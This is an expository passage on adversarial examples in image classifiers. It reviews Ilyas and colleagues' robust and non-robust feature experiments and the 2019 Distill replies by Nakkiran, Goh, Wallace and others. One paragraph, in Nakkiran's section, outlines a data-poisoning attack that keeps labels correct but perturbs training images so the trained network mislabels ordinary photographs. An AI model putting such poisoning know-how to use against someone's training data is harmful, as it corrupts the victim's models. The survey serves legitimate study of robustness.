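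Shifting the second measurement by 0.2 away from the true class lowers the average score from 5 to $-3$ and cuts the accuracy to about 9%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time, and still 78.8% when an attacker shifts that measurement by 0.2.

When both measurements are scaled to unit variance over the whole dataset, the first has a correlation of 0.71 with the label and the second 0.89. A worst-case shift of 0.2 lowers the first correlation to 0.57 and the second to $-0.89$, so at this budget the first measurement is a robust feature and the second is a non-robust one. The second is also the better predictor, and a classifier that ignored it would lose 14.6 points of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Overfitting does not cause the vulnerability, because these weights are the best possible for the true distribution.

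### Filtering a dataset through a trained network

Photographs do not come as a list of separate measurements, so nobody can simply delete the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter instead. For their "robust" dataset $D_R$ they took an adversarially trained network, whose features $F_C$ should be mostly robust, and aimed for a dataset in which those features predict the label as well as before and all others predict nothing:

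$$\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[y f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[y f(x)] \ \text{ for each } f \text{ in } F_C, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D_R}[y f(x)] = 0 \ \text{ for every other } f$$

They built each new training image as follows.

1. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and compute its penultimate-layer activations $g(x)$ in the adversarially trained network.
2. Pick a second training image at random, without regard to its label.
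3. Change the pixels of the second image by gradient descent until its activations are close to those of the first, by minimising $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1.
4. Add the result $x_r$ to the new dataset with the label $y$.

Starting from a random image removes the unwanted features. If a picture labelled "frog" starts out as a ship, the features the network does not use stay ship-like, and across the whole dataset they have no correlation with the labels. The method assumes that gradient descent does not change these features, which is hard to check because by definition the network does not compute them.

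As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. The images in this "non-robust" dataset tend to look like the starting image rather than the one whose activations they match, so most of the labels look wrong to a person. They also made a version of each dataset whose images started as random noise. They trained new networks on every set in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Attack budgets in the table are in the $L_2$ norm, where 0.25 is enough to change every pixel value by about one brightness level.

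| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust set, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust set, started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust set, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

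A network trained the ordinary way on the robust set withstood the smaller attack on almost half of the images, compared with 4.49% for one trained the same way on the original images. Since the training method and the number of pixels were the same, the data must account for the difference. This is a problem for any explanation of adversarial examples based only on the architecture, the training algorithm or the dimension of the input.

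A search produced the images in both the robust set and the non-robust control set, but training on the control set brought no robustness. The robust images probably lie off the data manifold, but the control rules out the explanation that they helped simply by covering more of the surrounding space, as Kindermans and Staats later did by adding noise.

The filtering was far from complete, since adversarial training still did much better. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network at a budget of 0.25, it kept 77.33% accuracy on the filtered images it had trained on, 62.49% on new images filtered in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. So some of the loss comes from a failure to generalise, and some from the difference between filtered and natural images. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps, or with a different loss function, lowered the accuracy by no more than two points,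 so a weak attack does not explain the gain. The gain is limited to small budgets, though. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with $L_\infty$ attacks, accuracy fell from 42.2% at 3/255 to 2.0% at 8/255.

The filtered images are unlikely to encode the weights of the network that produced them, because Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture.

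### Learning from wrong labels

A network trained on the non-robust set recognised ordinary photographs with 87.68% accuracy, which suggests that networks can learn to do this from patterns people cannot see. But the search that made the set's images had no perturbation budget, so it could have added visible traces of the labelled class. The two relabelled sets mostly address this problem by limiting the change to each image.

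For every training image $x$ of class $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and ran PGD against an ordinarily trained network:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

They then stored the result with the label $t$. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 steps and a budget of 0.5, which allows an average change of just over two brightness levels per pixel value. In the first set they drew $t$ at random for each image. In the second they always used the next class on the list, $t = (y+1) \bmod 10$, so all images of a class received the same wrong label.

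They did the same, with a budget of 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows the newly trained networks' accuracy on unaltered, correctly labeled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
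| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who studied the fixed-target set would learn to call every airplane a car and get almost every test image wrong. The network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the groups differ so much in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58% on a test set with those proportions.

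The two-measurement example shows how such training can work. An attacker moves the second measurement of every point by 0.2 towards the opposite class and then swaps the labels. The points with a positive label then average $-1$ on the first measurement and $+0.1$ on the second. The best linear classifier for these data has weights of $-1$ and 40, so the first weight has the wrong sign for ordinary data and the second has the right one. Although every label it was trained on was wrong, the classifier is right on 91% of ordinary data.

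The result is different if the second measurement predicts nothing. Suppose it averages zero in both classes, with the same standard deviation, and the attacked classifier gave it a large weight by accident. After the same attack and swap, the points with a positive label average $-1$ on the first measurement and $+0.2$ on the second, and the best weights are $-1$ and 80. The new classifier relies mainly on a measurement that is noise in ordinary data, and on that data it is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

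### Why the fixed labels are the stricter test

Using random labels does not fully isolate non-robust features, because a small perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog. An attack can shift it by at most 0.1, so it is clearly robust. When the labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, but each attack pushes it 0.1 towards the assigned label. It then averages $+0.1$ over images labelled "cat" and $-0.1$ over images labelled "dog". A network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this small correlation, without using any non-robust feature.

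Under the fixed rule, every image labelled "cat" in this two-class example is a dog, with a value of at least $-1$ and at most $-0.9$. The attack has weakened the false signal slightly but can't reverse it, so a network that uses the feature learns it backwards and does worse on ordinary images. In terms of the definitions, the fixed-target set $D_{\text{det}}$ aims for

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{det}}}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on } D\\ < 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on } D\end{cases}$$

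This is only an aim, since nobody can compute the expectation for every possible feature. Ilyas and colleagues checked it indirectly by remaking both relabelled sets with perturbations against an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of this size seldom change such a network's prediction, so they should add few hidden patterns. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped from 63.3% to 25.2% for random targets, and from 43.7% to 5.8% for fixed ones. The 25.2% is well above guessing, probably because traces of robust features leaked in. Leakage may explain part of the original 63.3%, but it can't explain the 43.7%.

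A second check tested which signal the networks had relied on. A network that had learned from the visible content of the fixed-target set should be accurate on test images relabelled by the same rule, with class $y$ becoming $y+1$.

| Network used to make the fixed-target set | Correct by the true label | Correct by the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

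When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new network's predictions followed the hidden patterns more than twice as often as the visible content, although about 40% of predictions matched neither label. The new network mostly learned to associate the visible content with its shifted labels when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network.

In a Reddit discussion of the paper, Ilyas, posting as andrew_ilyas, read the comparison as a sign that this network relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones. He added that neither kind can be called more important in general, partly because the answer depends on the size of the budget. The comparison may also overstate how much networks rely on non-robust features in natural photographs, because PGD pushes each image strongly towards its target and may make the patterns much stronger in the relabelled images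 than in natural ones.

Tuning could also have fitted the results to a particular test set. Ilyas and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by trying many combinations, and they had no useful validation set for the relabelled data because images held out from it also have the wrong labels. They therefore tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that other researchers had collected to resemble the original test set. Accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. A 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues also supports the main result, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10.

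### Transfer across five architectures

If non-robust features cause transfer, an architecture that easily learns the attacked network's features should also be easy to fool with attacks made for that network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each architecture on the fixed-target set, whose perturbations they had made against a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture on the original CIFAR-10 images and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it.

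Accuracy after training on the relabelled set rose with the transfer rate. Accuracy ranged from about 25% to 50%, and the transfer rate from about 60% to 100%, with VGG-16 well behind the others. The trend was the same under a stricter definition of transfer, which counts only attacks that produce the intended wrong class. It also held later that year, when Nakkiran made a set of attacks that did not transfer and new networks learned little from them.

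If attacks transferred only because networks extrapolate in similar ways away from the data, it would be hard to explain why the transfer rate tracks what an architecture can learn about ordinary photographs. But the sample has only five architectures, and one of them is the attacked network's own. Architectures that resemble a ResNet-50 might also score higher on both measures for some other reason.

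The feature account also fits the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had found between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, since both halves would contain the same predictive patterns. But Ilyas said in the Reddit discussion that his team's model of transfer doesn't cover transfer between different datasets.

### A model with two Gaussian clouds

The experiments depend on trained networks to decide which features are robust. To study the idea without them, Ilyas and colleagues analysed a problem in which everything can be calculated. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The clouds have the same shape, given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, and opposite centres:

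$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y \cdot \mu_*, \Sigma_*), \qquad y = \pm 1$$

The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and classifies a point by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The two-measurement example is a case of this model, with centres at $\pm(1, 0.1)$ and variances of 1 and 0.0025.

In the model, the attacker's budget uses Euclidean distance, which counts a shift of 0.2 the same in any direction. The classifier in effect uses Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations of the data. A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the data's first measurement but four standard deviations in its second. A non-robust feature exists wherever a change is small in Euclidean distance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

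The first theorem states that this mismatch determines how vulnerable the standard classifier is. It considers an attacker who pays a price $C$ for the size of the perturbation. If the variances are $\sigma_1^2, \ldots, \sigma_d^2$, the attacker adds this much to the loss, up to a constant factor:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2 - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, in which case the two distances agree. In the two-measurement example with $C = 800$, the added loss is about 3.0, nearly all of it from the second measurement. If both variances were 0.50125, which gives the same total, the added loss would be about 0.01.

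The second theorem describes what adversarial training learns. It finds the true centres, but in place of the true covariance it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The formula raises every variance, and raises small ones by the largest factor, so the classifier treats low-variance measurements as noisier than they are and gives them less weight. For the two-measurement example and an average perturbation size of 0.2, it raises the first variance from 1 to about 1.09 and the second from 0.0025 to about 0.06. The weight on the second measurement falls from 40 times the weight on the first to 1.8 times. The resulting classifier is right on about 88% of ordinary points, and on about 78% after the worst shift of length 0.2. It has given up about 11 points of ordinary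 accuracy for a gain of almost 70 points under attack.

The third theorem concerns the direction of the gradient. Several of the same researchers had reported earlier that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. In the Gaussian model, the gradient points along the weights. The theorem states that, for the least favourable pair of class centres, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the line joining the two centres. In the two-measurement example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from 83° to about 56°.

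The most accurate possible classifier in the Gaussian example tilts by almost the same angle as Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines, whose tilt they had blamed on overfitting. A large tilt alone therefore does not show whether a classifier has overfitted or learned a predictive feature. That depends on whether the low-variance direction also separates the classes in new data. The test error of Tanay and Griffin's classifiers rose as they tilted, so at least part of what they had learned was accidental. The networks trained on relabelled images did well on new photographs, which they could not have done with accidental patterns alone.

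The theorems are limited because their attacker tries to make a point look improbable under the fitted Gaussian, which is related to causing a wrong answer but not the same. The second theorem also lets the attacker meet the budget on average rather than for each point. This difference disappears only as the number of dimensions grows, so the theorem's numbers for two measurements are just an illustration. Making a classifier more robust also does not always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar dataset on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

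Results about Gaussian clouds may also fail to carry over to photographs. For example, *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on a simple two-class Gaussian problem after training on data perturbed by an arbitrarily strong attacker, even if the attack leaves almost every point effectively mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. The case for non-robust features in real images must therefore rest on the experiments with relabelled photographs, and the Gaussian model mainly shows that the idea is coherent.

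### The broad claim and the narrower one

The paper's introduction says that adversarial vulnerability results directly from sensitivity to features that generalise well. A footnote limits this claim to showing that vulnerability does arise from non-robust features, and leaves open whether it also arises in other ways. Engstrom and colleagues repeated this limit in August 2019, in a reply to published comments. They wrote that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also had not meant to claim that the dataset alone is responsible, since some architectures may be unable to learn certain non-robust features in the data.

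There is strong evidence for the narrower claim that standard PGD attacks on ordinary networks add patterns that help to classify new photographs, and that a network can learn these patterns even when everything visible in the image points to another class. If all the perturbations were quirks of the attacked network, accuracy in the fixed-target experiment should have been at or below 10%.

The experiments do not measure what share of a typical perturbation is predictive. A new network could learn from perturbations that are mostly quirks, as long as they also contain some real features of the target class. It would learn the quirks too, but they would have little effect on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy would come from the real features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that if the perturbations contained only a small amount of real features, a network trained on the fixed-target set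 should still have relied mainly on the visible content. Instead, it relied more on the perturbations, by 43.7% to 16.2%. This is a reasonable argument that the share is not very small, but it does not provide an estimate.

Ilyas and colleagues also respond to older explanations. Gilmer and colleagues had shown that nearby errors can be unavoidable in high dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues answer that adversarial training already produces fairly robust classifiers for standard datasets, so no such limit can fully explain why ordinary classifiers are fragile. They object to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues on the grounds that attacks also succeed where the linear approximation no longer holds, and that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust. They accept a theoretical result that robust classifiers need more training data, and think it follows from their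 own view, because a classifier that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that better regularisation, more data and fewer bugs will not be enough to defend classifiers. A perfectly trained classifier would still use any pattern that predicts the label, because the ordinary training objective does not include people's rule that a change of two brightness levels should not matter. The paper argues that people have to build that rule into training, as adversarial training does for one kind of perturbation. It also argues that if a network uses patterns that mean nothing to people, any explanation of its decisions that people find natural must leave out some of the patterns behind them.

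## 2019: adversarial examples that are only bugs, and other replies

Results about adversarial examples are easy to get wrong, because testing a network's robustness means attacking it, and a weak attack makes the network look strong. *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, therefore invited other researchers to test and criticise the May 2019 paper. In August it published six comments with the authors' answers. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the relabelled datasets and got the same effect. Nakkiran found the effect easy to produce, and it survived many changes of settings.

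The commenters accepted the results but disputed how to interpret them. Five comments bear on whether attacks exploit features or bugs. The sixth, by Reiichiro Nakano, is about copying the artistic style of one picture onto another.

### World 1 and World 2

Ilyas and colleagues had described two possible worlds to Nakkiran. World 1 is the bug explanation, in which the perturbation that changes a classifier's label from "dog" to "cat" has nothing to do with cats. In World 2, the feature explanation, the perturbation contains some features of cats.

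Engstrom and colleagues, the same six researchers, wrote in their joint reply to the comments that World 1 would be good news, because robustness might then only require models with fewer bugs, such as models that overfit less. Their relabelling results had convinced them that World 1 can't fully explain adversarial examples.

Nakkiran agreed with that conclusion but argued that the two worlds are compatible and both are real. To prove this, Nakkiran needed adversarial examples from World 1 for an ordinary photograph classifier.

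### Fooling one network while ten others stay correct

PGD steps towards the target class, so the perturbation can include real features of that class. For instance, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that gets a dog classified as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran looked for a way to remove this part of the perturbation and keep the rest.

The method uses ten extra networks $f_1, \ldots, f_{10}$. They have the same ResNet18 architecture as the attacked network $f$ and train on the same CIFAR-10 images, but from different random starting weights. For an image of class $y$ and a target class $t$, the search minimises

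$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

and projects each step back into the budget as usual. The first term is the ordinary PGD loss. The second is small only while the ten other networks still give the correct label.

In the first few steps, the second term has little effect. The ten networks are confident and correct, so their loss is close to zero, and the search behaves like PGD. If the image begins to fool them as well, their loss rises, and its gradient opposes the changes responsible but not changes that affect only $f$.

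A linear example shows what remains when the two loss terms have equal weight. Suppose each network's weights are the sum of a shared vector $s$ and a private vector $r_i$, with all these vectors of length 1 and mutually orthogonal. A PGD step of $s + r_0$ raises the attacked network's score for the target by 2 and a new network's score by 1. The combined loss gives a step of $r_0$ minus the average of the ten other private vectors, because the shared parts cancel. This step raises the attacked network's score by 1, lowers each of the ten others' scores by 0.1, and leaves a new network's score unchanged.

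Real networks may not divide so neatly, and the search has no access to the network later used to test transfer. Still, in the experiment the new attack almost never transferred to a freshly trained ResNet18. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the intended wrong class in the attacked network and in the new one. The last two columns show what a network learned from the fixed-target relabelled set, in which every image of one class is labelled as the next class.

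| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After relabelled training: correct by true label | After relabelled training: correct by shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The budget was 8/255 for the $L_\infty$ attacks and 2.5 for the $L_2$ attacks, five times the $L_2$ budget that Ilyas and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10. Each search took ten steps.

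A network trained on the new examples learned to label dogs as the next class, as a person would have, and it almost never gave an ordinary photograph its true label. Nakkiran concluded that the perturbations contain no features a network can learn from, and so are bugs in the sense of World 1.

The low accuracy could, however, have a second cause. The ensemble term rewards any change that raises the ten networks' confidence in the true class, so the perturbations may add hidden features of that class. A network trained on the relabelled set would then learn to associate those features with the wrong label too. The main claim holds in either case. Whatever the attacked network has in common with the others still indicates the true class, yet it predicts the target class, so the error must come from something specific to that network.

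Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples as bugs and thought the experiment strengthened their explanation of transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of transfer against learning for five architectures, it fell on the same trend line, with almost no transfer and almost no learning. A pure bug account also predicts no learning from attacks that don't transfer, but it doesn't easily explain the PGD rows, where a new network trained on attacks that do transfer learns something about ordinary photographs.

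Those rows also weaken the argument of Engstrom and colleagues that the predictive share of a perturbation can't be very small. They based this argument on their network having followed the perturbations more often than the visible content. The network in Nakkiran's $L_2$ replication did too, though by a smaller margin. In the $L_\infty$ replication, the network followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. An accuracy of 23.7% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so these perturbations did carry predictive features. But which signal dominates evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training, and the original figures are a poor guide to how large the predictive share is in general.

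Nakkiran also drew a security lesson from the original experiment, in which a network trained on dogs perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat" learns to recognise ordinary cats. Renaming the labels consistently doesn't change what a network can learn, so an attacker could leave every training label correct, perturb each image towards the next class, and expect the trained network to label ordinary photographs as the previous class. Based on the original results, it would do this 43.7% of the time, labelling cats "bird" and dogs "deer". Nakkiran derived this by symmetry and didn't run it as a separate experiment.

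### Black squares and white squares

The second part of Nakkiran's comment describes a classification task whose data contain no non-robust features for an attacker to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white, with pixel values near $+1$, or all black, with values near $-1$. Each pixel has random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, and 10% of the images have the wrong label.

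A linear classifier that checks the sign of the pixels' sum always recovers the colour. It still does after an attack that moves every pixel by up to 0.9, because no pixel changes sign. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Shifting each pixel by 0.01, about one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

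Memorising the wrong labels accounts for part of this fragility. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, so every white test image lies within 0.2 of some white training image labelled "black". A network that has memorised that label must change its answer somewhere between the two images. Any classifier that fits the noise is therefore vulnerable to changes of 0.2 per pixel, whereas fooling the sensible classifier takes changes of more than 0.9. The ResNet18 was twenty times more fragile than this explains. Nakkiran's intuition is that its output has to become very steep to fit the noisy labels.

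The task needs noise in the images, because no network can give identical white images different labels, and noise in the labels, because otherwise there would be nothing to memorise. The network was robust after one pass through the training data and became fragile only with further training.

These bugs lie close to the data. A shift of 0.01 leaves about 95% of the pixels within their normal range of noise and moves the rest barely outside it, so the perturbed squares are hard to distinguish from ordinary members of the dataset, even with a careful statistical test of single pixels. Like the errors Gilmer and colleagues found on spheres, the bugs lie in the gaps between training examples.

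Engstrom and colleagues called the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, as earlier theoretical work had already shown. They also pointed out that standard networks become vulnerable on this dataset only with label noise and overfitting, which supports their view that the data matter as well as the training method.

Whether photograph classifiers fail for the same reason depends on how much noise they memorise. The best possible accuracy on the squares is 90%, so a network that reaches 99.9% in training must have memorised a lot of noise. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) followed up the idea with simple theoretical models and experiments, and found that memorising label noise can make a network considerably more vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its accuracy on new data stays high. It also found mislabelled images in the training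 sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Adversarially trained networks did not learn the wrong labels of at least some such images, which suggests that robustness conflicts with memorising noise. But those networks also misclassified unusual images whose labels were correct.

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports experiments in which the labelling mistakes people naturally make reduced robustness less than mistakes spread uniformly at random. The squares have a lot of uniform noise, so they probably overstate how much this mechanism contributes to the fragility of ordinary image classifiers.

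### Is the definition of a non-robust feature empty?

Nakkiran says the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. They do have some under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but Nakkiran considers that definition vacuous because every dataset would have non-robust features under it.

However, a feature can be any function of the input, including one that behaves strangely where there are no data. For the squares, one such function gives $+1$ for white and $-1$ for black when every pixel is within the normal range of noise, and the reverse when any pixel is outside it. On the real data it agrees with the colour, and its correlation with the label is 0.8. With 3,072 pixels, some pixel is always very close to the edge of its range, so a tiny perturbation reverses the function's output and the correlation under attack is $-1$. The function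 therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although the data have no fragile pattern. The same construction turns any robust feature into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

Goh reached a similar conclusion with linear features, for which the calculation is exact. Let $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ over the data. The correlation with the label under the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is

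$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

For an $L_2$ budget, $\|a\|_*$ is the length of $a$. The first term measures how useful the feature is, and the second measures how much an attacker can subtract from that usefulness. The second term is large when the data vary little in the direction of $a$.

Goh computed the usefulness and robustness of the main directions in which CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs vary. The directions with fine detail were less robust than the others but also less useful, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust. Such features appeared only when Goh combined several directions, which could be done in two ways.

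The first is to add up many weak, fragile features. Suppose 400 uncorrelated directions each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.04 with the label. Their sum has a correlation of 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower this by 2.5, to $-1.7$. An attacker who reverses the sum is changing a pattern that predicts the label. Goh considers this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

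The other way is to contaminate a good feature, as in the earlier example of a cat-ear measure with an always-black pixel added. Suppose a robust direction with a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.8 is mixed with a direction that predicts nothing and has a standard deviation of 0.01. With weights of 0.02 and 0.98, the mixture's correlation is still about 0.8, and the same budget lowers it to about $-1.6$. The two constructions are almost the same under the definition, but an attack on the second changes almost only the useless part, so it is a bug in the ordinary sense.

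Engstrom and colleagues replied that such a mixture would fail the relabelling test. This depends on the attack reversing only the useless part, so that a new network links the robust part with the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues also added a remark to their paper that the framework may not exactly capture the intuitive idea of non-robust features, and that the experiments support a stronger statement than the definitions can express.

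The reply assumes that the new network can weigh the two parts separately. A network that could only compute the mixture as a whole would learn the right association and pass the test. The assumption is reasonable because real networks learn their own features, but it makes the definition depend on a fact about networks, which the definition was supposed to avoid. Part of Nakkiran's objection therefore remains unanswered. The experiments give good evidence of fragile patterns that networks can learn, but nobody in the exchange had a definition that identifies those patterns from the data alone, and Goh called finding one an open problem.

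### Traces of robust features in the random-label set

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn from the faint traces of robust features that leak into the relabelled sets. Goh first trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to be robust and took its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, Goh could prove their robustness to $L_2$ perturbations of 0.25 by direct calculation, without relying on an attack. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled sets, with only these ten features as input.

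With random labels, this classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test images right. With fixed labels it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The network trained on the CIFAR-10 random-label set reached 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger fraction of its accuracy than Goh's comment implies. Goh attributes at least 23.5 of 88 points to robust features, but 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. Subtracting 23.5 from 63.3 wouldn't isolate the contribution of non-robust features either, because guessing alone gives 10 points and a network may recognise the same image by both kinds of feature. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a deep robust network would have supplied richer features than a linear one.

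The fixed-label set avoids the problem because a small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the set partly for this reason. Goh agreed that the fixed-label result is more reliable, and found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its 44% accuracy. That accuracy is therefore the better figure to cite as evidence for the feature account.

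### Learning from wrong labels as distillation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, attributed the new network's accuracy to distillation, an explanation that does not depend on the perturbations. Distillation means training one network to imitate another by using the other's predictions as labels. The labels in the relabelled sets are such predictions, because the attacked network classifies each perturbed image as its assigned class. On this view, the new network is accurate because it learns to copy the attacked network, which was itself accurate.

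To show that a network can learn to classify images from wrong labels alone, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for just two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then used it to label the 50,000 training images and discarded every image it labelled correctly. This left 18,768 unperturbed images, each with the wrong label the network had given it. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

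In another experiment, Wallace used a network that classified MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy to label pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels then recognised 91.04% of real digits, though it had seen none in training. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the pictures to match the digits raised this to 94.5%.

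Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network must be copying features, as they had originally claimed. It can't be copying weights, since the relabelling experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network had learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs. It would then label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network could learn from that image that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Copying the old network's features would help only if they predicted something on new photographs.

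They also replied to the idea that training on enough of a network's predictions will reproduce the network, whatever the images contain. The labels on Nakkiran's examples also match the attacked network's predictions, yet training on them did not reproduce that network at all. Distillation does not obviously explain why a new network learns something about photographs from PGD examples but not from Nakkiran's.

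Wallace's strongest evidence for pure copying comes from a two-dimensional toy problem. A small network learned random labels for 32 random points in a square. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, gave 23 of those points their original labels. Random labels have no predictive pattern to pass on, so the second network must have copied some of the shape of the first one's decision boundary. But the problem was very small, and guessing would get 16 of the points right on average.

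Wallace's conclusion that the perturbations in the original experiment are not needed for learning holds when the wrong labels depend on what is in each picture, as with the horse on grass. It does not hold under the fixed rule, because only the perturbations could have supplied the correct association there. Wallace's results do show that learning from apparently mislabelled images is much less strange than it first seemed, and that good accuracy after such training does not by itself indicate non-robust features.

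### Small perturbations as one kind of distribution shift

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the feature account was right but too narrow. Researchers who study distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, already held that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations. Hendrycks and Gilmer saw the account by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of this principle, in which an attacker chooses the worst possible shift within a small size limit.

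They pointed to an experiment in which researchers removed everything but the finest detail from ImageNet photographs. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, but networks trained and tested on them still chose the right one of 1,000 classes about half the time. This independently supports the feature account. Nobody searched against a network to make these images, so the hidden patterns must already be in natural photographs and can't be by-products of PGD.

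Hendrycks and Gilmer also argued that adversarial training replaces one set of superficial patterns with another. It makes networks more resistant to fine-grained noise but less resistant to broad, smooth changes. In one test on images with artificial fog, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, while an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. They urged researchers to test models against many kinds of change and to stop treating small gradient-based perturbations as the whole problem.

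Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what a model should withstand. They disputed only the suggestion that the idea was already familiar. They wrote that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved, for example as a sign that decision boundaries were too close to the data.

### Features or bugs, depending on the search

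By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on the facts. Nakkiran wrote that standard PGD finds features, that bugs are also abundant, and that the search method affects which one an attack finds. Ilyas and colleagues cited Nakkiran's attack in their paper as an example of adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features.

*Robust Transferable Feature Extractors* (2022) reverses Nakkiran's idea and looks for perturbations that raise the loss of a group of separately trained networks. These perturbations do not depend on the quirks of any single network, so they are more likely to exploit features. The paper uses them to train a component placed in front of existing classifiers to protect them from attack.

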